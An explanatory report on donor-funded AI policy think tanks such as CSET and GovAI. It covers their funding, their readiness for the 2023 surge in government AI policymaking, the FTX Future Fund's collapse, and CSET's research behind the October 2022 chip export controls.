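# Philanthropy-funded AI policy think tanks founded 2016–2022 and how ready they were for 2023

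## The institutes, their funders and the test of readiness

Between 2016 and 2022, private donors paid for new institutes that study how governments should deal with artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford. Much of the money came from people who expected AI to become far more powerful and wanted governments to have competent advice by then. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a year the British and American governments were writing AI policy in a hurry. It is much harder to determine how much of the institutes' work governments went on to use than how much the institutes had ready at that point.

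### Why AI had so few think tanks

A policy think tank is a research organisation that writes for decision-makers rather than for other scholars. Its staff publish reports, brief officials, testify to legislators, comment on draft rules and train people who later take government jobs. CSET's main funder, Open Philanthropy, explained the founding grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), and the plans described there cover most of these activities. CSET was to follow technology in the countries that American policymakers watch, write papers and briefings with practical options, and prepare staff and students for policy jobs.

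An AI policy think tank needs funders and readers, and before 2016 there were few of either. Most governments saw AI as a branch of computer science, and the policy questions it raised, on subjects such as drones and privacy, went to specialists in those subjects. A few university groups, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (founded in 2005), studied advanced AI, but they wrote mostly for academics. Official interest then grew. The White House released a strategic plan for AI research in 2016, and Congress created a National Security Commission on AI in 2018. When Georgetown University announced CSET, its founding director, Jason Matheny, said that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply. He had an interest in saying so, because he had just received a large grant to supply that analysis, but the new commission suggests that he was right about the demand.

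Some donors also gave because they were concerned about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of these donors, and many of the people they funded, came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good.

### The roster

Matheny ran IARPA, the American intelligence services' research agency, before he launched CSET inside Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, dates the announcement to 28 February 2019. Nearly all the early money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grantmaker that spends mainly the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. CSET had $55 million for five years, which by Georgetown's account made it the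 largest American centre on AI and policy. Its founding team included former officials of the Central Intelligence Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon.

According to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it in 2018 within the Future of Humanity Institute, as successor to research groups at Yale (2016) and Oxford (2017), and it became an independent non-profit in 2021. Open Philanthropy is its largest funder. GovAI had grown to 25 people by May 2024 and spent $3.9 million in 2023, according to its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024). That spending was about a third of the annual value of CSET's founding grant. GovAI was probably even smaller when ChatGPT appeared.

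The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London think tank that works on extreme risks, including AI, pandemics and biological weapons. It was founded in about 2019 and is not part of a university. CLTR's *About* page places it "in the heart of Whitehall", the government district. Its co-founder Sophie Dannreuther had worked across seven government departments, according to *Sophie Dannreuther*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The main early funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given CLTR over $2.8 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. The fund is a process for advising wealthy donors on which grants to make. Its *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb as the funders of one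 round. Open Philanthropy is not among the funders the EA Forum lists up to June 2022, but it later made a three-year grant, recorded in its *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support*.

The smallest of the group was the Legal Priorities Project, an independent organization for legal research on existential risk and future generations. Harvard researchers founded it after the idea came out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in 2018. The EA Forum's *Legal Priorities Project* gives 2020 as the founding year, though the project's own staff date it to late 2019. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, provided its first two rounds of funding, according to the project's introduction of itself. In 2022 it had the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff and spent about $1.1 million. It is now called the Institute for Law and AI.

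Three other institutes had different donors and mostly different concerns. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study how AI affects workers, people subject to automated decisions, and the power of technology companies. It had a small staff and money from charitable foundations. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London in 2018 with £5 million for its first five years. Stanford University opened its Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) in March 2019 with money from individual donors and companies. Stanford HAI is much larger than a think tank because academics from across the university take part, and policy is only part of its work.

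RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) are older than this generation of institutes. RAND grew out of research for the US Air Force in the 1940s, and CNAS opened in 2007. But both took money from Open Philanthropy, the donor behind CSET and GovAI. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach on *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, and used its argument that technological superiority is not the same as security to justify the CSET grant. Its grant listings also include a $2.5 million gift to RAND in 2025. Matheny left CSET for government and became head of RAND in 2022. The two older organisations are a useful comparison because they already had contacts in Washington built up over years or decades. If they served governments in 2023 as well as the new institutes did, the case for funding work on AI looks stronger than the case for building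 new institutes to do it.

The institutes also share people. Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy, studied Chinese AI in Beijing as an affiliate of GovAI, and then helped found CSET. In 2024 she sat on GovAI's advisory board with a programme officer from Open Philanthropy. Jonas Schuett moved from the Legal Priorities Project to GovAI in 2022 and stayed on the project's board. A citation from one of these institutes to another is therefore little evidence that anyone outside the group has read the work.

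### What changed between November 2022 and November 2023

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes the pause letter. It asks AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, publishes the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it.
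- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs a long executive order that directs American agencies to study and manage a wide range of risks from AI.
- 1–2 November 2023: Britain hosts the first global AI Safety Summit, which 28 countries attend, and launches a national AI Safety Institute.

Two terms became common in official papers over these months. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and British ministers built their 2023 programme around it. "Compute" means the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the chips that supply it. Policymakers care about compute because it is easier to count and control than software.

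GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in that year's annual report that governments and companies felt pressure to act but did not know what to do, and that concrete proposals and experts to hire were in short supply. The Legal Priorities Project saw the same change but was less sure it was good. Its staff expected that some of the newly interested officials would grasp how powerful AI was without taking seriously the problem of getting it to do what its makers intend, and might then lock in bad rules.

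### Readiness

An institute counts as ready here if it has usable written work, trained people, secure money and access to officials before demand arrives. The timing matters most. GovAI staff wrote or contributed to more than 60 pieces between January 2023 and March 2024. That output is good evidence that GovAI had people and money in place when ChatGPT came out, but it is no evidence that GovAI already had finished work to offer, because those pieces did not exist yet.

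The Legal Priorities Project worked hard but still fell short on each count. Its review of 2022 is unusually frank.

The project had seven peer-reviewed papers and chapters accepted in 2022, a lot for the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers. But much of that output concerned legal protection for future generations in general, and a survey of law professors is little help to an official who has a month to draft a rule on AI models. For 2023, the staff planned to shift towards reports and primers, which they could finish faster than journal articles and tailor to particular decision-makers.

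The project's main bottleneck was people. It advertised four senior research posts in early 2022, received 79 applications and hired one person, because most applicants were new to the issues it worked on. Funding was adequate but short-term. The staff raised about $1.3 million in 2022 and needed at least another $1.1 million to stay the same size through 2023. Funding for their summer school became available only in late April, which left them very tight deadlines. They found talks with policymakers so useful in choosing what to work on that they later wondered whether they should have started them sooner.

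None of this makes the project a failure. Its staff had begun to move towards AI before ChatGPT was released. It was set up to do research, and would have had to be a different kind of organisation to have a draft clause ready in the spring of 2023.

Early preparation is also risky, which is easy to overlook in hindsight. A donor who funds advice years ahead of demand may find that nobody asks for it, or that the advice is wrong because the technology has turned out differently. Open Philanthropy listed this among its reservations about CSET in 2019, writing that the benefits and risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, so the grant could "easily" turn out to be premature. It made the grant anyway, reasoning that if AI kept advancing quickly, demands for government action would become more frequent, and the effects of that action would depend on details nobody could yet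 foresee.

### Uptake

Uptake is a government's use of an institute's work. It has four levels, from weakest to strongest:

1. The government, or a witness before it, cites the work.
2. Officials ask the institute for advice.
3. The government borrows the institute's staff, often through a secondment, in which the home institution remains the employer.
4. The government adopts the institute's text or design.

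An invented example shows why the first level proves much less than the last. Suppose that in 2021 an institute publishes a report recommending that companies that rent out compute notify the government within 45 days of any customer who passes a stated limit, with an exemption for weather forecasting. In 2023 a professor testifies to a Senate committee about AI and cites the report in a footnote. The footnote shows that the professor, or an assistant, knew of the report. It doesn't show that any senator opened the report or that the committee did anything about the subject.

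Now suppose instead that a bill has a clause on rented compute with the same 45 days, the same limit and the same exemption for weather forecasting. Any one of these could be chance, but all three together are very unlikely unless the drafters used the report or something that copied it. Even then, the report and the bill might both have taken the details from an older regulation, so a careful reader looks for earlier texts before crediting the institute, whereas the footnote offers nothing comparable to check.

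Citations are the least important kind of uptake but the easiest to document, because they are public. Advice is usually given in a private memo or a meeting, and a seconded researcher's drafts go out under the government's name. A count of citations can therefore make an institute look more or less active than it was.

### What an annual report is worth

Much of the evidence on the middle two levels comes from the institutes themselves. Their annual reports are good for headcounts, spending and dates, and they contain facts that an institute would have no reason to invent. GovAI's report for 2023, for example, records that Lennart Heim, its leading specialist on compute, left for RAND. The reports are also one of the few places where institutes disclose private work. GovAI states there that it wrote memos for British policymakers and sent staff on secondment to the Department for Science,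 Innovation and Technology.

These reviews are also fundraising documents. GovAI's includes a donation link. The Legal Priorities Project asked readers for support in its review of 2022 and kept a fuller version, with confidential updates, for major donors and close collaborators. An institute seeking money has an incentive to list the memos that officials praised and leave out those that got no reply. The project's staff reported positive feedback from policymakers "in multiple jurisdictions" but named none of them. This may well be discretion, but it means outsiders can't check the claim.

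Some of GovAI's claims that can be checked are weaker than they first appear. Its annual report lists three citations of *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper that several of its researchers helped to write, in testimony to the House of Representatives, testimony to the Senate, and the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety. The citations are real, but they are not three separate signs of official interest, because the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio both gave the Senate testimony and chaired the scientific report, and the report's project manager, Ben Clifford, was a research scholar at GovAI.

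The same annual report describes a GovAI paper on know-your-customer rules, which would require companies that rent out computing power to check who is renting it, and adds that the American government is now exploring such measures. It links to an executive order from January 2021, at least two years older than the paper. The idea was already government policy when the paper came out, so the paper could not have prompted it, though GovAI may still have influenced how officials later worked out the details.

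## How the grants worked, and what the collapse of FTX disturbed

Funding is the easiest part of readiness to check, because donors publish sums, dates and sometimes their reasons. CSET's founding grant is the best-documented case. Open Philanthropy explained at some length why it was giving $55 million to an organisation that barely existed, what it wanted in return and what might go wrong, so readers can compare its forecast with what happened.

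### Why the founding grant was so large

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Open Philanthropy's staff estimated in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They also saw few obvious things to fund because the field was so new.

Open Philanthropy expected governments to want to act on AI sooner or later but could not say what they should do, so it funded a think tank whose staff might be able to work that out when the time came. It also worried about the advice governments were already getting, because it thought American national security officials often cared too much about being ahead in technology. In its view, some of the most important dangers of advanced AI were accidents and "emergent effects", which appear only when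 the parts of a larger system interact. Its examples were arms races, and first strikes by a country that fears losing its weapons if it waits. Officials who think only about staying ahead could make such dangers much worse. This helps to explain why the money went to a security think tank under a former intelligence official, who could talk to them as a colleague.

Open Philanthropy had a historical model for what such a grant might achieve. Luke Muehlhauser, who also handled the CSET grant, opened the funder's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* with the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991. He wrote it while Joe Biden was president-elect. As the Soviet Union was breaking up, the American foundations Carnegie and MacArthur paid for a task force on the danger of stray nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for Ash Carter and his co-authors to present their report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard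 Lugar. Carter then helped draft the law under which the United States paid to dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser said that he was not comparing AI to loose nuclear weapons, and that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything in AI governance that mattered as much.

Open Philanthropy calls its approach "hits-based" giving, which means accepting that many grants will achieve little, provided that a few achieve a great deal. This approach can tolerate a report that nobody reads, but a report that does harm is more serious, as Muehlhauser showed with a small calculation. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of producing nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 40 − 20 =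 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000.

He thought this kind of uncertainty was especially common in AI governance. He did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of a catastrophe or increase it by favouring AI development in countries with lower safety standards. That made CSET easier to justify than a campaign for a particular law, since better-informed officials seem useful either way.

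Open Philanthropy said the $55 million grant was large by its own standards partly because a new centre needs a long commitment to get started. The grant came to $11 million a year, enough to offer senior officials jobs that would outlast a single project.

### How the reservations held up

Open Philanthropy published four reservations along with its reasons for funding CSET. CSET's staff reviewed the text before publication, so the list may be milder than the funder's internal assessment, but it is still specific enough to test, at least partly.

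Jason Matheny's leadership of CSET was a substantial part of the case for the grant, and Open Philanthropy wrote that if he left, it "would need to reconsider" its support. He left for the White House in 2021, about two years into the five-year grant. In January of that year, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, still described him as CSET's leader when it listed an extra $8 million for the centre. By August, with Matheny gone, Open Philanthropy had recommended another $38.92 million over three years, or nearly $13 million a year, a higher rate than in the original grant.

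Open Philanthropy's notice of the August grant is a single paragraph that doesn't mention Matheny or any reconsideration, though the funder may have reconsidered privately. The new director, Dewey Murdick, was a safe choice from the funder's point of view because he had run CSET's data science from the start and, like Matheny, had worked at IARPA. CSET depended less on one man than Open Philanthropy had feared, or at least Open Philanthropy decided so within months. Matheny's departure also partly served the grant's purpose, because preparing people for government jobs was one of CSET's three goals. Open Philanthropy kept its confidence in Matheny too, and later gave RAND $6 million to spend at his discretion.

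Despite the worry that advice might come too early, the five-year grant was still running when demand for advice rose. OpenAI released ChatGPT three years and ten months after the award, and the grant ran until just after the British summit of November 2023. A three-year grant would have ended in January 2022, before most of the demand arrived. This was partly luck, because the funder's estimates of when AI would matter spanned decades and it had no particular reason to expect a rush in 2023.

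According to CSET, reports by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service had already cited its work by the time of the second 2021 grant. CSET also lists the National Security Commission on AI and CNAS, but these deserve little weight because Matheny sat on the commission and CNAS took money from the same funder. The other citations show that some officials were using the research by 2021, though they are weak evidence that the advice was good.

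Open Philanthropy also feared that CSET, by drawing attention to AI as a security matter, might prompt heavy regulation too soon. Events do least to settle this reservation. Congress passed no general law regulating AI developers before 2023, so the fear did not literally come true. But the government did intervene heavily in October 2022 by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Someone who thinks those controls made an arms race more likely could say they were exactly the harm the funder had in mind, while someone who thinks they bought time for safety would say the opposite, so Muehlhauser's question about whether an intervention helps or hurts was still open.

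The remaining reservation was that any new organisation meets difficulties nobody foresaw, which is true but too vague to test.

### Adding up CSET's money

Open Philanthropy lists three grants to CSET from these years.

| Award date | Amount | Term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2019 | $55 million | five years |
| January 2021 | $8 million | not stated |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million | three years |
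| Total | $101.92 million | |

CSET described the last of these differently, announcing that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, which took its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, also reported the $42 million and called it CSET's third round of funding.

The two 2021 grants come to $46.92 million, so the $42 million is most likely the August grant plus $3.08 million whose source is unclear. The founding grant plus $42 million is only $97 million, so to reach "more than $100 million" CSET must also have counted either the $8 million from January or money from its smaller donors, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the Public Interest Technology University Network. If it counted the $8 million, the total is $101.92 million on Open Philanthropy's figures and $105 million on CSET's. The lower total is safer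 because it comes from the donor's own list of grants.

This averages about $14.6 million a year over seven calendar years, a third more per year than the founding grant alone provided. The end date matters more for readiness than the sum. CSET had secured its money through 2025, so when officials started asking urgent questions about AI in 2023, its managers did not have to spend the year raising money for the next year's salaries.

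### GovAI's smaller budget, and what a long grant allows

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021, the year it left Oxford, to support its work over several years. Open Philanthropy gave CSET about twelve times as much that year.

Like CSET, GovAI got most of its money from Open Philanthropy. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund a little over $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds, which pools gifts from many donors, a little over $170,000. Open Philanthropy supplied about four-fifths of that total, but its true share was probably somewhat lower, because GovAI also thanked the Center for Emerging Risk Research and an anonymous non-profit donor, neither of which is on the EA Forum's list.

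The money that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) raised in 2021 would have lasted about a year at its 2023 rate of spending. GovAI could grow beyond that because its main donors committed money for several years at a time. In 2023 it drew on $4.2 million, some new and some committed earlier, and spent $2.5 million of this on staff and contractors. When it published those accounts, it was about to secure a further commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its costs for two years.

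The usual alternative is project money, where a donor pays for a specific report by a set date. The institute has to find the next project while still writing up the last one. It can hire people only for the length of the project, which rules out many senior people, and it has little reason to study a question that no donor has asked yet. Murdick said that CSET's funding let researchers choose the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". He told The Hoya that they could also spend long enough on a subject to find information that was not easily available.

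He had just received the money and was unlikely to criticize its terms, but his point is sound. Officials in 2023 asked questions that a donor in 2020 would not have written into a contract. An institute could be ready for them only if someone had paid for general knowledge of the subject, or for data that might prove useful.

The drawback of long grants is that the donor gives up a regular check on the work. A project funder sees a product every year and can stop paying, while the holder of a five-year grant could spend much of that time on work that nobody wants. Open Philanthropy gave CSET more money after about two and a half years, by which time the centre had published over 120 reports and employed more than 50 people full-time. The new money shows that the funder was satisfied, but it is weaker evidence that governments were. Murdick conflated the two in calling it a "huge tangible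 validation".

### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field seemed to have found another donor on the scale of Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had gone into finance with the stated aim of giving away what he earned. At the end of February his foundation opened the FTX Future Fund for projects to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle manage $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). The higher figure is about ten times what Open Philanthropy committed to CSET over seven years.

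The FTX Future Fund worked very differently from Open Philanthropy. Its staff wanted to test ways of giving away large sums quickly, and reported making 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by late June. They gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to hand out, and usually decided on each proposal within 72 hours. They also funded 69 of the more than 1,700 applications they received through an open call.

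Open Philanthropy did set one rule, that universities could add no more than 10% to a project's direct costs for overheads such as buildings and administration. Universities commonly charge far more than that on government grants. If Georgetown accepted the same limit in 2019, at most $5 million of CSET's founding grant went to the university's general costs.

AI received 76 of the 262 grants but only about $20 million, less than biological risks and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million) or effective altruism itself ($34 million). Much of that was for technical research or training:

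- $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of language models
- $1.5 million for work at Cornell's mathematics department on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend
- up to $490,000 for a summer programme in which as many as 100 students would study machine learning and its safety

Policy work got smaller sums. The Federation of American Scientists, a long-established policy organisation in Washington, received $1 million to employ two people for three years to work on high-skill immigration and AI policy. AI Impacts, a small research group, received up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of AI researchers about when they expect machines to outperform people.

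Some of the largest gifts went to organisations with close ties to the fund. Fortune (2022) reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, received $13.9 million. Longview, which advises donors and makes grants of its own, received $15 million. Its website listed two advisers who were also on the Future Fund's team: the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, and the philosopher Will MacAskill.

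The fund's entire staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy and less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out. In their resignation letter, quoted in Fortune (2022), they said the fund would be unable to honour "many committed grants". Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and their colleagues gave grantees an email address and promised to try to answer questions in a personal capacity.

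If the fund had only promised a grant, the grantee did not get paid, even if it had already hired someone because of the promise. Grantees that had received the cash had to worry about a clawback. In an American bankruptcy, the estate, which gathers the failed company's assets and divides them among creditors, can demand the return of some payments the company made before it collapsed. A charity that received $1 million in June 2022 and spent it all on salaries by October might have to repay FTX's creditors with money that other people had given it for something else.

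### GovAI's exposure through Effective Ventures

The collapse of FTX affected GovAI through the charity that held its money, although GovAI did not name FTX among its donors for 2021 or 2023. When GovAI left Oxford in 2021, it used a fiscal sponsor instead of setting up its own charity. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives money and employs staff for a project that has no legal entity of its own. GovAI's sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose legal entity later changed its name to Effective Ventures.

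The arrangement gives a small institute a payroll, accounts and a board of trustees that it doesn't have to set up itself. But all the projects legally belong to one charity. If a bankruptcy estate seeks to recover money that one project accepted, the claim is against the charity and could affect all its other projects.

Effective Ventures' British and American charities together agreed to pay FTX's estate about $26.8 million, roughly the amount they had received from FTX, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. That is nearly seven times what GovAI spent in 2023. Britain's Charity Commission put the British charity's repayment at $4,246,503 in a passage of its report that Habryka quoted on the EA Forum. That leaves about $22.5 million for the American charity. Both charities paid with money that had come from FTX or that donors had given for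 the purpose, so GovAI's own funds do not appear to have gone to FTX's creditors.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, announced an inquiry into the British charity in January 2023 because FTX had been a major funder. Cryptonewz's *FTX-Funded Charity Effective Ventures Acted ‘Diligently’ Protecting Funds* reports that the inquiry found that the trustees with no connection to FTX had acted quickly to assess the risk and protect the charity's assets. An internal investigation had already found no evidence that trustees knew of Bankman-Fried's fraud. But the inquiry was still open when Effective Ventures settled, around the end of 2023, and the Commission took no part in the settlement. GovAI spent its busiest year so far inside a charity that was under investigation and, for most of that time, did not know how much it would have to repay.

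GovAI's results show no obvious damage from this. The institute took 24 people on its three-month fellowships in 2023, twice as many as the year before, and it kept hiring. The burden came later and fell mostly on staff time. Effective Ventures decided to turn all its projects into separate organisations, and did not expect to keep sponsoring several projects afterwards. GovAI planned to set up legal entities in both Britain and the United States during 2024, which it expected to take "significant staff time". It also expected independence to make it easier to work in other countries. But it had to build the administration that fiscal sponsorship had let it put off in 2021, just as demand for its advice was rising.

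### Who was weaker in 2023

Nobody seems to have kept a full account of who replaced the Future Fund's missing grants. This matters less for the think tanks, because they had relied so little on the fund. Open Philanthropy's grants covered CSET's costs. GovAI's large donors in 2023 were Open Philanthropy, the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous giver, and small donors added over $100,000. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had grown mainly on money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Other foundations and universities supported the institutes concerned with AI's present harms. All of these organisations had found their main backers before the Future Fund existed, which is probably the main reason they escaped harm when it collapsed.

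The Legal Priorities Project is the institute most likely to have started 2023 in a weak position. But its trouble was the common problem of relying on short grants. It would have been looking for money that winter even if FTX had not failed, though the search can't have been easier with one large donor gone.

Even a very small organisation could survive the collapse. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American research group that works on AI among other dangers, had a budget of about $350,000 a year. GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) says that FTX's philanthropic arm was "for a brief time" a major funder of the field. GCRI had enough in reserve to operate until early 2024. It responded to the collapse by publishing a statement that organisations should examine the people who offer them money.

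The losses probably fell hardest on individuals. Of the Future Fund's first 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000, and more than 30 paid for people to learn new skills or change careers, many of them to work on AI. Presumably some recipients had received their money by November and others had not. The think tanks' own budgets did not depend on these grants, but they needed trained people, who were already scarce, as the Legal Priorities Project had found when it tried to hire. An institute's accounts would not show that a student had given up on AI policy in December 2022 because a grant fell through.

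The collapse also deprived the institutes of possible future grants. The FTX fund had talked of giving away $1 billion in a year. It could have paid for a second CSET, and after ChatGPT it would have been easy to argue for one. Without the fund, the institutes depended more on Open Philanthropy than before. GovAI wanted more donors to make itself more resilient and planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Open Philanthropy gave it four more grants, worth about $4.4 million.

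## CSET's research on chips and the export controls of October 2022

CSET spent part of its long grant on research into computer chips. Between December 2019 and January 2021, its researchers worked out how the United States could stop China from making the best chips for AI. On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before ChatGPT came out, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of both advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. By then several of CSET's people had gone to work in the White House. The controls on machines closely followed CSET's reasoning, but the controls on chips went against some of it, because its researchers had mostly wanted China to keep buying foreign chips and so depend on them.

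Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sells listed goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It can list a product, such as a type of chip, or a buyer, such as the telecoms company Huawei.

### From compute to a few machines

By 2020 the largest AI systems needed so much computation that its cost limited who could build them. A short CSET brief that accompanied its main report on chips put the cost of training DeepMind's leading systems at between $5 million and $100 million. Computing accounted for nearly 30% of OpenAI's spending in 2017. *The AI Triad* (2020), by Ben Buchanan, then at CSET, describes AI as the product of algorithms, data and compute. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) cites Buchanan's paper and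 calls compute a "core dependency" of large-scale AI. AI Now had different donors from CSET, so the citation is some evidence that CSET's work reached beyond the groups its own donors funded.

Compute is also easier to withhold than software or data. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, compared general-purpose AI software to a machine shop in which engineers build specialised tools. Companies choose to give this software away because outsiders improve it for free and new employees arrive already knowing how to use it, and an export control would have to stop them. Flynn also thought that controls on most datasets would do more harm than good, and that existing rules already covered the military ones.

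Ordinary chips are a poor substitute for AI chips. A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip in a laptop, can do many kinds of work but does much of it one step at a time. An AI chip does huge numbers of identical calculations at once. It also calculates with less precision, which takes fewer transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip). Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) do most AI training. The best AI chips also have very small transistors, which run faster and use less electricity. Manufacturers label each generation of transistors in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The newest in 2020 was 5 nm.

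CSET estimated that only 8.5% of the world's chip factory capacity could make chips at 16 nm or better, and that American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms controlled nearly all of it. Those factories buy their equipment from an even smaller group of firms. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90% of the equipment market, and six companies had 78%, according to Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*.

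Chipmakers have the fewest suppliers to choose from in photolithography, which uses light to print a circuit pattern on silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the newest chips require, and each costs more than $100 million. For the next-best type, argon fluoride immersion, ASML's only competitor is Nikon of Japan.

Flynn pointed out that ASML made only a few dozen of its most advanced lithography machines a year, and that their size and rarity would make them hard to smuggle or steal. Khan thought China would "very likely" fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, mainly because it lacked engineers with the unwritten know-how that comes from experience. The most advanced Chinese factories could already make 14 nm chips, but Khan wrote that without foreign machines they would eventually be limited to 90 nm at best, which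 is useless for competitive AI.

### What an older chip costs

This matters only if China can't get by with older chips. Khan and Mann (2020) built a cost model in *AI Chips* to test whether it could.

The model starts from a hypothetical 5 nm GPU with 90.7 billion transistors and an area of 610 square millimetres. A standard wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips, holds an average of 71.4 of these GPUs. Khan and Mann estimated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC charged $16,988 for a 5 nm wafer, so each chip cost $16,988 ÷ 71.4 = $238 to make. Design added $108, and packaging and testing added $80, for a total of $426, according to Leiphone's *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020).

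A 16 nm wafer cost only $3,984. But 16 nm transistors are larger, at about 25 million per square millimetre instead of 149 million, so the same 90.7 billion transistors would take up about six times as much silicon. No factory could make a single chip that large, but the comparison still works for pricing transistors. One wafer holds enough of them for 12 of the imaginary GPUs, at about $331 each.

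| Generation | Price of a wafer | GPUs' worth of transistors per wafer | Manufacturing price per GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | 12 | $331 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | 40 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | 71.4 | $238 |

The prices come from the TechSpot article *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*, and the third column is calculated from them. On manufacturing price alone, the 7 nm version is slightly cheaper than the 5 nm version, and the 16 nm version costs 39% more than the 5 nm version, a gap too small to justify reorganising American trade policy.

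Most of old chips' cost disadvantage comes from running them, because their larger transistors waste electricity. CSET found that state-of-the-art chips were at least 10 times as cost-effective as old ones, counting both manufacturing and operation over a chip's typical life of three years. It defined state-of-the-art as 16 nm or smaller, which includes every chip in the table, so the tenfold penalty applies to generations older than those listed.

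CSET then multiplied this by the advantage of using chips designed for AI, which were 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective for training as ordinary CPUs. The combined range was 100 to 10,000. CSET also equated an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU with 26 years of progress in CPUs. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, and CPU efficiency was doubling every 2.6 years.

The larger range overstates what export controls could do. A country without the newest chipmaking machines can still design chips specially for AI and make them with older transistors, which would keep all of the advantage from specialized design. Controls on chipmaking equipment take away only the advantage from newer transistors, which CSET put at a factor of 10 or more. Losing that advantage might raise the cost of $100 million of computing to $1 billion, which would ruin most companies' plans, but a government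 could pay it for a project it cared about.

*Defying Moore* goes further, claiming that specialised 12 nm chips can outperform 7 nm and 5 nm technology on deep-learning tasks. If so, the newest generation matters less than CSET thought. But 12 nm is still advanced by CSET's threshold, so this would not help a country limited to 28 nm.

CSET researchers also doubted that compute would matter so much for long. In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser noted that the compute used to train record-setting models had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown more than elevenfold a year. At that rate and at constant prices, a $10 million training run would grow to about $1.3 billion after two years and $15 billion after three. They concluded that the trend could last only a few more years and that researchers would have to rely more on better algorithms. They were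 right that the old pace could not continue, though companies went on spending far more on compute every year. Their paper slightly weakened the case for chip controls, since a rival short of chips can work on algorithms instead.

### Keeping China dependent

Khan and Flynn wanted to restrict exports of chipmaking machines so that China would have to keep importing chips. A country that buys its AI chips from Taiwan or the United States has to worry about losing its supply, and its suppliers can refuse a particular customer, such as a weapons laboratory. If those suppliers refuse every customer in the country, they lose that influence, and the customers start looking for a domestic producer.

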